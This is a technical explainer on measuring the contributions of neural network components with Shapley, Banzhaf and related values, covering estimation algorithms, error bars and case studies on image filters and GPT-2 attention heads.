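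The original objection does not apply directly to components, because the analyst measures v by running reduced systems instead of averaging over unknown inputs. But Shapley values can still be misread in a similar way. Suppose the average outputs in the table were the scores of a system with two components. The first component would have a Shapley value of zero, even though deleting it from the full system would raise the score from 1 to 1.25. Deleting only the second would leave the score at 1, although its Shapley value would be positive.

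*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows when such mismatches can occur. If every added component raises the score of every coalition, the sign of a Shapley value always matches the effect of removing that component from the full system. Without this condition, only the leave-one-out score is certain to match, because it is defined as that effect. Attention heads often fail the condition, since removing one can improve the score. Naudot and colleagues also construct a game in which the scores vary but every Shapley value is zero.

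### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a feature's attribution reveals how the model will respond to a change in that feature. Its theorem covers methods, including SHAP, whose shares add up to the total and which treat each feature separately when the model is a sum of single-feature functions. If the model is flexible enough, any attribution can occur with any behaviour near the input, so someone who sees only the attribution cannot be sure of predicting the model's response better than by guessing.

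This is a worst-case result, but experiments on trained networks agreed with it. SHAP did about as well as random guessing at identifying whether to raise or lower a feature, and whether the model was sensitive to it. Simpler methods, such as taking the model's gradient, could do better on tabular data, though not on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model many times.

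The proof relies on a gap between the input and the baseline examples that represent missing features. A model can behave differently near the input than farther away, and the attribution mixes the two behaviors. The theorem does not cover a component that is either on or off, because it has no states in between. But the problem returns for adjustable components, so a Shapley value obtained by switching an expert off does not show whether a slightly higher routing weight would help.

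A related limit does apply to components, because very different games can have the same Shapley values. If A, B and C contributed 37, 34.5 and 14.5 points with no interactions, their Shapley values would be the same as in the example, but removing A would lower performance by 37 points instead of 16.

Li and colleagues prove a more general result that holds for any kind of player. They judge a ranking by adding the players one at a time, best first, and summing the scores after each addition. With three or more players, a change to the game can alter which order is best while leaving every Shapley value the same. In the example, the Shapley order of A, B, C gives scores of 60, 65 and 86, which total 211, while A, C, B gives 60, 75 and 86, which total 221.

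Li and colleagues also give an example of how averaging shares over tasks can mislead. The Shapley ranking gives the best possible order in each of two four-player games, but the worst possible order in the game formed by adding their scores together. A random search found this example instantly, although its scores probably jump about more than a real system's would.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a version checked in the proof language Lean, that no ranking of features that carry nearly the same information can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies on the first of two such features, and another run produces an equally good model that relies on the second. A ranking faithful to both models has to change between them, so it is not stable. It can be kept stable only by leaving the two features unranked, which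 makes it incomplete. Components that substitute for each other could exchange roles between training runs in the same way. This matters to a researcher who wants to generalise from one model to the whole architecture, but not to an engineer working on one trained model.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proposes attribution to groups of features instead. Attribution can also be to groups of components.

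### Giving every coalition equal weight

The Banzhaf value is the plain average of a component's marginal contributions, with equal weight for every coalition:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

This is the component's expected contribution if a separate coin toss decides whether each of the others is present. For A, it is the average of 60, 5, 65 and 16.

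| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 37 | 34.5 | 14.5 | 86 |
| Banzhaf value | 36.5 | 34 | 14 | 84.5 |
| Leave-one-out score | 16 | 11 | 21 | 48 |

The missing 1.5 points come from the interaction among all three components, which is worth 6 points. The Shapley value gives each component 2 of those points, and the Banzhaf value gives each 1.5. The gap can be much larger. If ten components are all essential to a score of 100, each has a Shapley value of 10 but a Banzhaf value of about 0.2.

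Shapley and Banzhaf values often differ less in their rankings than in their totals. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that the two measures often rank features similarly in tree models, where the Banzhaf value is also convenient to compute. Another advantage of the Banzhaf value is that merging two components never changes their combined value. A and B together have 70.5 points whether the analyst lists them separately or as one component, although merging them changes C's value.

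In large systems, the Shapley and Banzhaf values weight coalitions very differently. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, coalitions of 60 to 83 heads get about 95% of the Banzhaf weight but only about 17% of the Shapley weight. The Banzhaf value therefore depends almost entirely on networks missing roughly half of their heads. This makes it better suited to studying how components work in badly damaged networks than to making decisions about a nearly complete one.

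The weighted Banzhaf value allows the other components to be present with a probability other than one half. If each tool in a system is available 90% of the time, independently of the rest, the values are 19.9 for A, 15.4 for B and 19.4 for C. These figures estimate how much each tool contributes in service, when the others are sometimes unavailable. Li and colleagues report that weighted Banzhaf values and the related Beta Shapley values have often done better than ordinary Shapley values in practical tasks.

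### Counting only coalitions that can occur

*Explainability is NOT a Game* suggested that Shapley values mislead partly because they include sets of features that should not count. Component games can also include impossible coalitions, and there are several ways to leave them out.

In 1977, Roger Myerson proposed an allocation rule for players who can cooperate only through a network of links. If a coalition consists of unconnected groups, its new score is the sum of the groups' scores. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of the game with these new scores. It is the only rule that gives each connected group exactly its own score and gives any two linked players equal gains from their link.

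Adding up the scores of separate groups makes sense for profits, but often not for test results. If A and B can communicate only through C, adding their scores gives the coalition of A and B 120%. C's share would then be −3.8, even though C improves every coalition it joins. For a system that gives one answer, it makes more sense to use the better group's score, which is 60% here. C's share then rises from 14.5 to 16.2, because A and B now need C to work together.

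The Owen value, which Naudot and colleagues also analyse, is useful when components belong to known groups. It averages over orders in which each group arrives as a block. If A and B form one group, A gets 36.5, B gets 34 and C gets 15.5, which add up to 86. The Owen value also solves the problem of splitting a component. If the analyst lists A as two halves but keeps them in one group, the halves share 37 points and the values of B and C stay the same. However, two components with identical effects can get different shares if they belong to different groups.

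A mixture-of-experts layer that always runs eight experts needs another kind of restriction, because it cannot run with fewer. The analyst could average each expert's marginal contribution over all orders of arrival, counting it as zero whenever the expert is among the first eight. Each share then measures what an expert adds to a layer that can already run, and the shares add up to the full score minus the average score of coalitions with exactly eight experts.

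### Matching the measure to the decision

| Decision | Suitable measure | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pay suppliers from a fixed sum | Shapley value, or Owen value if one supplier provides several components | A, B and C get 43%, 40% and 17% of the money |
| Prune one component | Leave-one-out score | Drop B and lose 11 points |
| Prune several components | The score of the system without the whole set | Dropping A and B loses 76 points, not 27 |
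| Debug a failure | The change in score on the failing inputs when one suspect is removed or replaced | If A alone solves a task that the full system fails, remove B and C in turn |
| Reroute inputs | The difference in score when the same inputs go to another component | A and B both solve 60% alone, so compare them on each type of task |
| Plan for outages | Weighted Banzhaf value, using measured availability | At 90% availability, C is worth almost as much as A |

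## Computing the values and what it costs

Measuring v takes most of the computation in a Shapley analysis. Scoring each coalition requires a full run of the reduced system on the test tasks, while the arithmetic afterwards usually takes little compute. The total therefore depends mainly on how many coalitions the analyst has to score.

### Scoring every coalition

A system with n components has 2^n coalitions, including the empty one. The formula uses every coalition's score, so computing exact values requires scoring all of them unless the game has a known structure.

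| Components | Coalitions | Time at 1 second each | Time at 1 minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 seconds | 32 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes | 17 hours |
| 15 | 32,768 | 9 hours | 23 days |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days | 2 years |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 34 years | 2,000 years |

The analyst can score coalitions in parallel, so enumeration is usually practical for 10 to 15 components, and for about 20 if each score takes a second or less. A driver with five tools has only 31 non-empty menus. The analyst can also use the full table of scores to compute the leave-one-out scores, the Banzhaf values and all the interactions without running anything else.

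Larger systems have no general shortcut to exact Shapley values. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) notes that computing them is #P-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time.

### When one solver is enough

Some games have a structure that makes exact values easy to compute. Suppose several models attempt the same problem, and a coalition scores 1 if at least one of its members solves it and 0 otherwise. If the models join in random order, the first solver to join raises the score from 0 to 1, and models that join later add nothing. If k models can solve the problem, each is equally likely to be the first solver to join, so each gets 1/k. The other models get zero.

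By additivity, a model's share of a whole benchmark is the average of its shares of the individual problems. With T problems, this gives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{x_{it}}{k_t}$$

where x_it is 1 if model i solves problem t and 0 otherwise, and k_t is the number of models that solve it. Problems that no model solves count as zero. Twenty models then need 20 runs of the benchmark instead of a million coalition scores.

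If two models succeed independently, with rates of 0.8 and 0.6, both solve 48% of the problems, only the first solves 32%, and only the second solves 12%. The first model's Shapley value is 0.32 plus half of 0.48, which is 0.56. The second's is 0.12 plus 0.24, which is 0.36. The values add up to 0.92, the chance that at least one model succeeds. Success rates alone don't determine these values. If the second model solved only problems that the first also solves, the values would be 0.5 and 0.3 at the same success rates.

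Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, applied Shapley values to competitions between SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. They preferred Shapley values to leave-one-out scores, which penalise strongly correlated algorithms.

The formula works only if there is a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, such as a proof checker or a good set of software tests. Without such a check, a driver choosing between two conflicting answers may pick the wrong one, and a larger coalition can then do worse than its best member. The analyst then has to measure the coalitions instead of relying on the formula.

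### Sampling random orders

A Shapley value is an average over all orders of joining, so the average over a random sample of orders is an unbiased estimate of it. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, use this method to choose which sentences a language model should read. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Put the components in a random order.
2. Starting from the empty coalition, add them one at a time and score each new coalition.
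3. Record each change in the score for the component that has just joined.
4. Repeat for M orders and average the changes recorded for each component.

Estimating Shapley values from M random orders of n components takes about M × n coalition scores. The standard error of a component's share is s/√M, where s is the standard deviation of the score changes recorded when that component is added. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders.

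The score changes in any single order add up to the full score minus the empty coalition's score. The estimated shares therefore have the correct total even after sampling only one order, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual shares are accurate.

Sampling errors matter most when there are many components, such as the 256 Mixtral experts that Dixit and colleagues analysed. Suppose an analyst samples 1,000 orders for a system of this size, which takes about 256,000 coalition scores. If the complete system has an accuracy of 0.878 and the empty one scores zero, the mean share is 0.878/256, or 0.0034. If a typical component's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05 (an assumed figure), the standard error of its estimated share is 0.05/√1,000, or 0.0016, which is almost half the mean share.

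An average component's share is then about two standard errors above zero. A component with half the average share would be hard to tell apart from one that does nothing. For two components with independent errors, the standard error of the difference is 0.0022, so their shares must differ by about 0.0044 before the analyst can be 95% confident about which is larger. That difference is larger than the mean share, so many of the lower ranks would be close to arbitrary. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the mean share would take about 21,000 orders and 5.4 million coalition scores.

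### Running each order backwards

A simple improvement is to follow each random order with its reverse. In the example with A, B and C, A adds 60 points in the order A, B, C and 16 in the order C, B, A, for an average of 38. The other two pairs of orders average 38 and 35. These averages vary far less than A's contribution in a single order, which ranges from 5 to 65.

The gain is even clearer when comparing A's share of 37 with B's 34.5. Separating them by two standard errors would take about 1,600 independent orders, but only about eight orders in reversed pairs. In any one order, whichever of the two joins first gets the credit for their overlap, and reversing the order gives the other its turn. If all interactions in a game are between pairs of components, one order and its reverse give the exact values. (In this tiny game, of course, enumeration takes only eight scores.)

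*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why pairing works in general. Shapley values depend only on the difference between each coalition's score and the score of its complement, which contains all the other components. Suppose a system has three components, A, B and C, and the score of A alone and the score of B and C together both rose by 10. A would add 10 more points when it joined first and 10 fewer when it joined last, and no component's share would change. An order and its reverse produce these complementary coalitions, so the part of the scores that doesn't affect the Shapley values cancels out.

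Pairing does not always help. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that it also halves the number of independently chosen coalitions, which can increase the error.

### Truncation and bandit search

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) combines random orders with two shortcuts to find the most important of the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier. A filter is a unit that responds to a particular visual pattern.

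The first shortcut is truncation. The algorithm starts with the complete network and removes filters in random order. Once accuracy falls below a set floor, it counts the contributions of all remaining filters as zero. Removing about 10% of the filters at random ruins Inception-v3's accuracy, so truncation avoids more than 90% of the runs in each order.

Truncation relies on small coalitions being useless. This is often true of filters in a tightly connected network, but it is a bad assumption for tools, since one tool may solve most tasks by itself. Truncation also leaves any score remaining at the cut-off uncredited, so a sensible floor is close to what the system would score by guessing.

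The second shortcut comes from research on multi-armed bandits, the problem of finding the best slot machines without playing all of them equally often. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's Shapley value. It samples a filter only while that interval contains the current k-th largest value, because a filter whose interval lies above or below that value is clearly in or out of the top k. The algorithm stops when no undecided filters remain. Ghorbani and Zou set k to 100 and allowed a small tolerance for near-ties.

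On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the bandit algorithm needed on average 8.7% of the samples that ordinary sampling needed. The algorithm is designed only to find the top group, so it doesn't guarantee the order of the rest, but in this test the full rankings had a correlation of 0.988.

Even with both shortcuts, the Inception-v3 analysis took 21 hours on 100 12-core machines. Ghorbani and Zou report 3,000 orders, most truncated after fewer than 1,500 removals. That implies up to about 4.5 million coalition scores, each on a batch of 128 images. The paper gives a total of 45 million, ten times the product of its own figures.

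### Regression estimators

In permutation sampling, each coalition score affects the estimates for at most two components, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. Regression can use every score to estimate every share. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in their 2017 paper, gives each component a fixed number of points and predicts a coalition's score by adding up its members' points. It then finds the points that best fit the measured scores by weighted least squares, with this weight for a coalition S:

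$$w(S)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The points must add up to the full coalition's score minus the empty coalition's score. If the regression includes every coalition, the best-fitting points are exactly the Shapley values, no matter how strongly the components interact.

With A, B and C, all six coalitions of one or two components have the same weight, so the regression reduces to averaging each component's score alone with its leave-one-out score, which gives 38, 35.5 and 15.5. These add up to 89 instead of the required 86, so subtracting 1 from each gives the same 37, 34.5 and 14.5 as before.

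For larger systems, the analyst samples coalitions. KernelSHAP draws them in proportion to w, which favours very small and very large coalitions. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) instead proposes sampling by leverage score, which measures how much a single data point can influence a regression. Here, this means choosing a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability, then a random coalition of that size.

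Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP software across eight datasets. Pairing each coalition with its complement cut the error by about three quarters or more in every setting of their sample-size experiment. They also proved that the number of scores needed for a good fit grows slightly faster than the number of components.

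Leverage SHAP does not assume that components act independently, but its error bound is larger when an additive model fits the scores poorly, so a system with strong interactions needs more samples.

### Exploiting sparse interactions

Other estimators model the interactions as well. They write v as a sum of terms, one for each group of components T. Each term has a coefficient F(T), which is added if an even number of the group's members are present and subtracted if the number is odd. This is the Fourier transform of v, and the Shapley values follow from it:

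$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\ |T|\ \mathrm{odd}}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

For A, the relevant coefficients are −18.25 for A alone and −0.75 for all three components. The formula gives 2 × (18.25 + 0.25) = 37. Groups of even size do not contribute, for the same reason that paired sampling works.

There are as many coefficients as coalitions, so the transform saves nothing unless most coefficients are negligible. The SPEX algorithm (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few groups matter and that those groups are small. It picks its coalitions according to an error-correcting code, so that it can decode which groups have large coefficients without testing each group. Kang and colleagues used it on inputs of about 1,000 words or other parts. It predicted the outputs of language models up to 20% more accurately than methods that ignore interactions.

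SPEX still needs many model runs, about 20,000 for 100 inputs according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own method matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs by also assuming that important large groups contain important smaller ones. On two tasks, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one member from an important group were also important.

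ProxySPEX scores random coalitions and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The algorithm then extracts the coefficients from the trees. Total time fell about threefold for a small language model and about fivefold for a model that matches images with captions, which was less than the reduction in runs.

The extra assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. A task that needs three tools at once satisfies it, because its Fourier coefficients are equally large for the single tools, the pairs and the trio. But the trees did worse in simulations where the important groups contained no smaller important groups.

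*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) also reports the tenfold saving but notes that researchers still find complex interactions between words hard to interpret. This difficulty matters less to an analyst who needs only the Shapley values.

### The best estimators of 2026

Fumagalli and colleagues combined several of these ideas in an estimator called OddSHAP. It scores complementary pairs of coalitions, uses boosted trees to find important groups of odd size, and then runs a regression that includes those groups. They compared it with other methods on eight games in which the players were input features, such as words or parts of an image. Each method used about 100 coalition scores per player. The table gives each method's squared error as a percentage of the error from permutation sampling with the same number of scores.

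| Estimator | Language model, 14 players | Image model, 16 players | Synthetic data, 60 players | Crime data, 101 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage SHAP | 12% | 29% | 20% | 28% |
| Boosted trees alone | 58% | 38% | 38% | 196% |
| RegressionMSR (trees with a correction) | 5% | 8% | 7% | 21% |
| OddSHAP | 7% | 11% | 1% | 5% |

The squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled, so it would need about 80 times as many scores to match OddSHAP on the synthetic data. Boosted trees alone can converge to the wrong values even with unlimited samples, which OddSHAP and RegressionMSR both avoid. OddSHAP has an advantage only with more than about ten scores per player, because with fewer it falls back on the trees.

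The same comparison included a method that treats all interactions among five or more players as zero. It did very well on most of the tree-based models, but its errors on the language and image models were about 2.6 and 4.4 times those of permutation sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues confirmed that interactions among many players are mostly negligible in the tree-based models but still matter in the neural networks. Estimators that rule out these interactions may therefore be unreliable for studying parts of a neural network.

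*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, November 2026) presents an estimator that uses the scores already measured to choose the next coalitions. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unmeasured scores and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then scores the complementary pair of coalitions that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values.

Across 14 games with 14 to 111 players, ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 scores, though other methods beat it on a few games with at most 20 players. It sometimes matched OddSHAP's accuracy with about half as many scores. However, ShapleyOG needs time to choose coalitions, from under a minute for 1,024 scores to about a quarter of an hour for 8,192 in the larger games. OddSHAP was therefore faster when each score took 0.01 seconds, but ShapleyOG did better when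 each took 0.1 seconds or more.

Running a language model on a set of test tasks nearly always takes longer than 0.1 seconds, so ShapleyOG looks like the best first choice for most component games too large to enumerate. The evidence for this is indirect, because Rundel and colleagues tested ShapleyOG on explanations of single predictions. An analyst can check this by picking 12 components, leaving the others on, scoring all 4,096 coalitions of the 12, and comparing the estimates from several methods with the exact values.

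*Adalina* (2026) presents an adaptive method whose memory use grows linearly with the number of components. The method can also estimate Banzhaf values and other averages of marginal contributions. Its guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of the number of scores, as in ordinary sampling.

Another approach is to train a network to predict Shapley values directly. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, did this for the words and image regions that a model receives, and their predictor was 187 times faster than KernelSHAP. Training the predictor requires many estimated Shapley values, so this approach is worthwhile when the analyst needs separate values for thousands of inputs, but would be wasteful for a single set of component shares.

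### Error bars and when to stop

A share without an error bar is hard to use, but there are several ways to calculate one. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. Ghorbani and Zou used the empirical Bernstein bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ and allows for rare, large contributions:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{M}}+\frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(M-1)}$$

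Here R is the range of possible marginal contributions. Chen and colleagues give a bound that covers all n components at once and needs only the maximum score B, if scores start at zero:

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}}$$

The three methods give very different results for the system with 256 components and 1,000 orders. Taking R and B as 1 and a confidence level of 95%, the margins are:

| Method | Margin of error | Coverage |
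|---|---|---|
| Two standard errors | ±0.003 | One component, approximately |
| Empirical Bernstein | ±0.013 | One component |
| Chen and colleagues' bound | ±0.136 | All 256 components |

The last margin is 40 times the mean share, so the bound is too loose to be useful here. Ordinary standard errors are usually the most informative, but they can be too small for a component that matters in only a few orders. For example, a component may be essential only when its three substitutes are all absent, and a short run may contain few such cases. Regression estimators do not record separate changes for each component, so the analyst can repeat the whole estimate with fresh coalitions and report how much the shares vary. ShapleyOG calculates an uncertainty for every share, but this is trustworthy only if its statistical model suits the game.

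To compare two components, the analyst should subtract one's change from the other's in each order, or each reversed pair, and calculate the standard error of those differences. Combining the components' separate standard errors as if the changes were independent can be misleading. For A and B, the standard deviation of the difference in a single order is about 50 points, but assuming independence would give 36.

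Sampling more orders does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having a limited set of test tasks. With 200 tasks and an accuracy near 50%, the score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The analyst can estimate the effect on the shares by drawing new sets of tasks at random from the originals, with repeats allowed, and recalculating. Because of additivity, this takes little computation if the shares for each task have been saved.

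The decision that the values will inform should determine when to stop sampling. If the aim is to keep the best 20 components, sampling can end once the 20th is clearly ahead of the 21st, or once the difference is too small to matter. The threshold should be in points of the score, because guaranteeing each share to within a fixed percentage is NP-hard, as Musco and Witter note.

The analyst should also choose in advance when to check the results, such as after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 orders, and use wider intervals to allow for the repeated checks. Checking after every order and stopping as soon as two components separate will too often mistake chance for a real difference. If the budget runs out before two components separate, the published ranking should show them as tied.

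## Neurons and attention heads: what coalitions show that single removals miss

Scoring thousands of coalitions is worthwhile only if removing components one at a time would miss something important. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) gives an example from a language model whose first layer has 16 attention heads. The table shows the model's accuracy on a test task after zeroing some of those heads.

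| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| Heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 | 0.151 |
| Four other heads | 0.847 |

The accuracy drops from removing each of the four heads separately add up to 0.37, but removing all four together lowers accuracy by 0.69, almost to the 0.129 that remains when all the layer's heads are removed. The four heads partly compensate for one another, so head 3 looks dispensable when it alone is removed but might matter a great deal once heads 6, 14 and 15 are gone. Testing this would take a run with only those three removed. Scoring all 16 coalitions of the four heads would take ten runs beyond those in the table.

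### Filters in an image classifier

Ghorbani and Zou provided the best-known early evidence for coalition-based rankings in 2020, when they ranked the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 with the truncated bandit algorithm described above. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images, and did not retrain the network afterward. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 randomly chosen filters had no effect.

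Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter for recognising one kind of object, such as zebras. They compared Shapley values with three simpler rankings, based on the size of a filter's weights, the strength of its activations, and its leave-one-out score. In the four classes they present, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values damaged recognition of that class most effectively, while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

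Conductance, which uses gradients to estimate how much of a prediction passes through each neuron, was a stronger competitor. Reducing Inception-v3 to random guessing took about twice as many removals with conductance as with Shapley values. On pictures of carousels, accuracy was 20% after removing the top ten filters ranked by Shapley value and 64% after removing the top ten ranked by conductance. The two methods needed similar amounts of computation.

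These tests suit the Shapley ranking because they remove many filters at once, as the sampling algorithm does. Because of truncation, the ranking comes almost entirely from networks that keep most of their filters. The results are therefore good evidence about which filters a nearly complete network depends on, and weaker evidence about small coalitions.

Negative Shapley values were also useful for finding filters that hurt accuracy. A smaller network that classified faces by gender was right for only 54.7% of Black women. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised this to 81.9% and average accuracy across four groups from 84.9% to 91.7%. Removing 105 filters chosen by conductance, more than the Shapley method removed, raised the average to 88.7%.

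In another test, the score was higher when an attacker fooled Inception-v3 with slightly altered images. Removing the 16 filters with the highest values cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on normal images fell from 74% to 67%. Ghorbani and Zou note that an attacker who knew about the removals could still design a new attack. The ranking from this test correlated at only 0.3 with the ranking for ordinary accuracy, so a filter's importance depended heavily on which score was used.

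### Large weights and important neurons

Judging a neuron's importance by the size of its weights takes even less computation, because it requires no test runs. Dixit and colleagues tested this method in networks that recognise handwritten digits, with a single hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons. They compared each neuron's Shapley value with the average absolute size of its incoming and outgoing weights.

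Among networks trained without regularisation (a penalty that discourages large weights), the correlation was close to zero in those with up to about 50 neurons, roughly the number the task required, and rose in larger ones. With regularisation, it was high at every size, especially under L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and pushes many of them to zero.

Dixit and colleagues suggest that in a network with no spare neurons, every neuron contributes, so weight size distinguishes them poorly. When there are spare neurons, a few can dominate and acquire the largest weights. Their removal tests fit this explanation. In regularised networks of 200 neurons, removing the 40 with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 made no difference. Without regularisation, accuracy was still about 50% after the top 40 were removed.

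The common claim that large weights do not imply importance therefore holds mainly for small, unregularised networks. In the regularised ones, ranking by weight size would have agreed fairly well with the Shapley values, with very little computation.

### A task with a known circuit

The two-name task is useful for studying coalitions of attention heads because researchers already know a lot about how GPT-2 small solves it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls the task indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands over a drink, and the text breaks off just before the name of the person who receives it. The model should continue with "Mary". It gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of cases.

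Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 heads with seven roles, which together form a circuit, a part of the network that carries out one behaviour. Its main steps are:

1. Duplicate Token heads detect that John has appeared twice. Previous Token and Induction heads work together to detect the same thing by another route.
2. S-Inhibition heads use this signal to steer later heads away from John (the S stands for subject).
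3. Name Mover heads copy the name they attend to, which is now Mary, to the output.

Two other groups of heads complicate this account. Negative Name Movers lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. Backup Name Movers normally do very little, but they start copying the name when the regular Name Movers are removed. Removing a Backup head from the intact model therefore has almost no effect, and removing a regular Name Mover has less effect than it would without the backups.

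### Ten heads in 1,024 coalitions

Aghilar and colleagues chose ten of these heads and scored every coalition by its logit difference. This took about 21 minutes on one processor. They replaced each absent head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, and they repeated the analysis on five samples of 30 prompts.

The table shows how much each head changes the score when added to a coalition. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero. Unlike a leave-one-out score, an "added first" score is measured with the other nine heads in the game ablated and the heads outside the game still working.

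| Head | Role | Added first | Lowest contribution | Highest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 0.19 |
| 9.9 | Name Mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.78 |
| 7.3 | S-Inhibition | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| 7.9 | S-Inhibition | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| 8.10 | S-Inhibition | 0.42 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
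| 5.5 | Induction | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.51 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.32 | 0.16 | 1.12 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.44 |

Aghilar and colleagues divide a head's highest contribution into three parts instead of reporting Shapley values. The unique part is the head's lowest contribution, the redundant part is the gap between its lowest contribution and its contribution when added first, and the synergistic part is the gap between its contribution when added first and its highest contribution. Heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 look useless or harmful when added first, but their synergistic parts are 1.02, 0.59 and 0.46.

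The circuit suggests why the Name Movers look so poor when added first. The heads that steer them away from John, the four S-Inhibition heads, are all among the ten in the game. A Name Mover that joins the empty coalition therefore has nothing in the game to steer it, and may well copy the wrong name. The 26-head version of the game fits this explanation. Its two Negative Name Movers, which suppress whichever name they attend to, raised the score by 1.05 and 1.17 when added first, as they would if they were attending mostly to John.

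Head 9.6, by contrast, has a redundant part of 1.37 and almost no synergy. Most of this "redundancy" is interference, because 9.6 lowers the score by 1.21 in its worst coalition, whereas a head that only duplicated others would add nothing once they were present. Aghilar and colleagues link this to backup behaviour, although Wang and colleagues list 9.6 as one of the three regular Name Movers. The profile of 9.6 also depends on which components are included. In the 26-head game, its redundant part fell to 0.76 and its synergistic part rose to 0.64.

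The lowest and highest contributions each come from one of the 512 coalitions that a head can join, so they show the range of its contributions but not how common each value is. A Shapley value is an average of these contributions, so it lies between the two. The six heads whose lowest contribution is positive therefore have positive Shapley values. For the three Name Movers and head 4.11, the table does not give enough information to determine the sign of the Shapley value. Anyone with the 1,024 scores could compute the exact values without running the model again.

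The same scores also show which heads work together. For two heads i and j and a coalition S without them, the interaction is

$$v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

For each pair of heads, Aghilar and colleagues report the largest positive interaction across all coalitions as synergy and the size of the largest negative one as redundancy. Pairs of one Induction and one S-Inhibition head had an average synergy of 0.38 and almost no redundancy, which makes sense because S-Inhibition heads use the signal that Induction heads provide. The Induction head and the Duplicate Token head had a redundancy of 0.23 and no synergy, as one would expect of two heads that provide the same information.

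The evidence about heads with the same role is less clear. Aghilar and colleagues predicted that redundancy would dominate in such pairs and say that the results agree. But in the ten-head game, pairs of Name Movers averaged 0.27 for synergy and 0.17 for redundancy, and pairs of S-Inhibition heads averaged 0.20 and 0.04. Redundancy was slightly higher only in the 26-head game.

### What one number cannot express

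Aghilar and colleagues use a three-way XOR to show what is lost when a report gives only one score per component or per pair. This function takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If a coalition's value is the average output when only its inputs are known and the others are random, every coalition except the full one has a value of 0.5, because an unknown input can always flip the output. The full coalition's value is the actual output.

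| Score | When the output is 1 | When the output is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each input | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| Piece for each pair | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index of each pair | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Piece for all three inputs | 1/2 | −1/2 |

The Shapley values are correct as shares, but they would be the same if the three inputs each contributed 1/6 independently. A chart of the pieces for pairs would show no interaction. The Shapley interaction index does show one, because it averages a pair's interaction over coalitions. That interaction is zero without the third input and ±1/2 with it, so the index is ±1/4. People often read a negative index as redundancy, but no input here can substitute for another, whatever the output.

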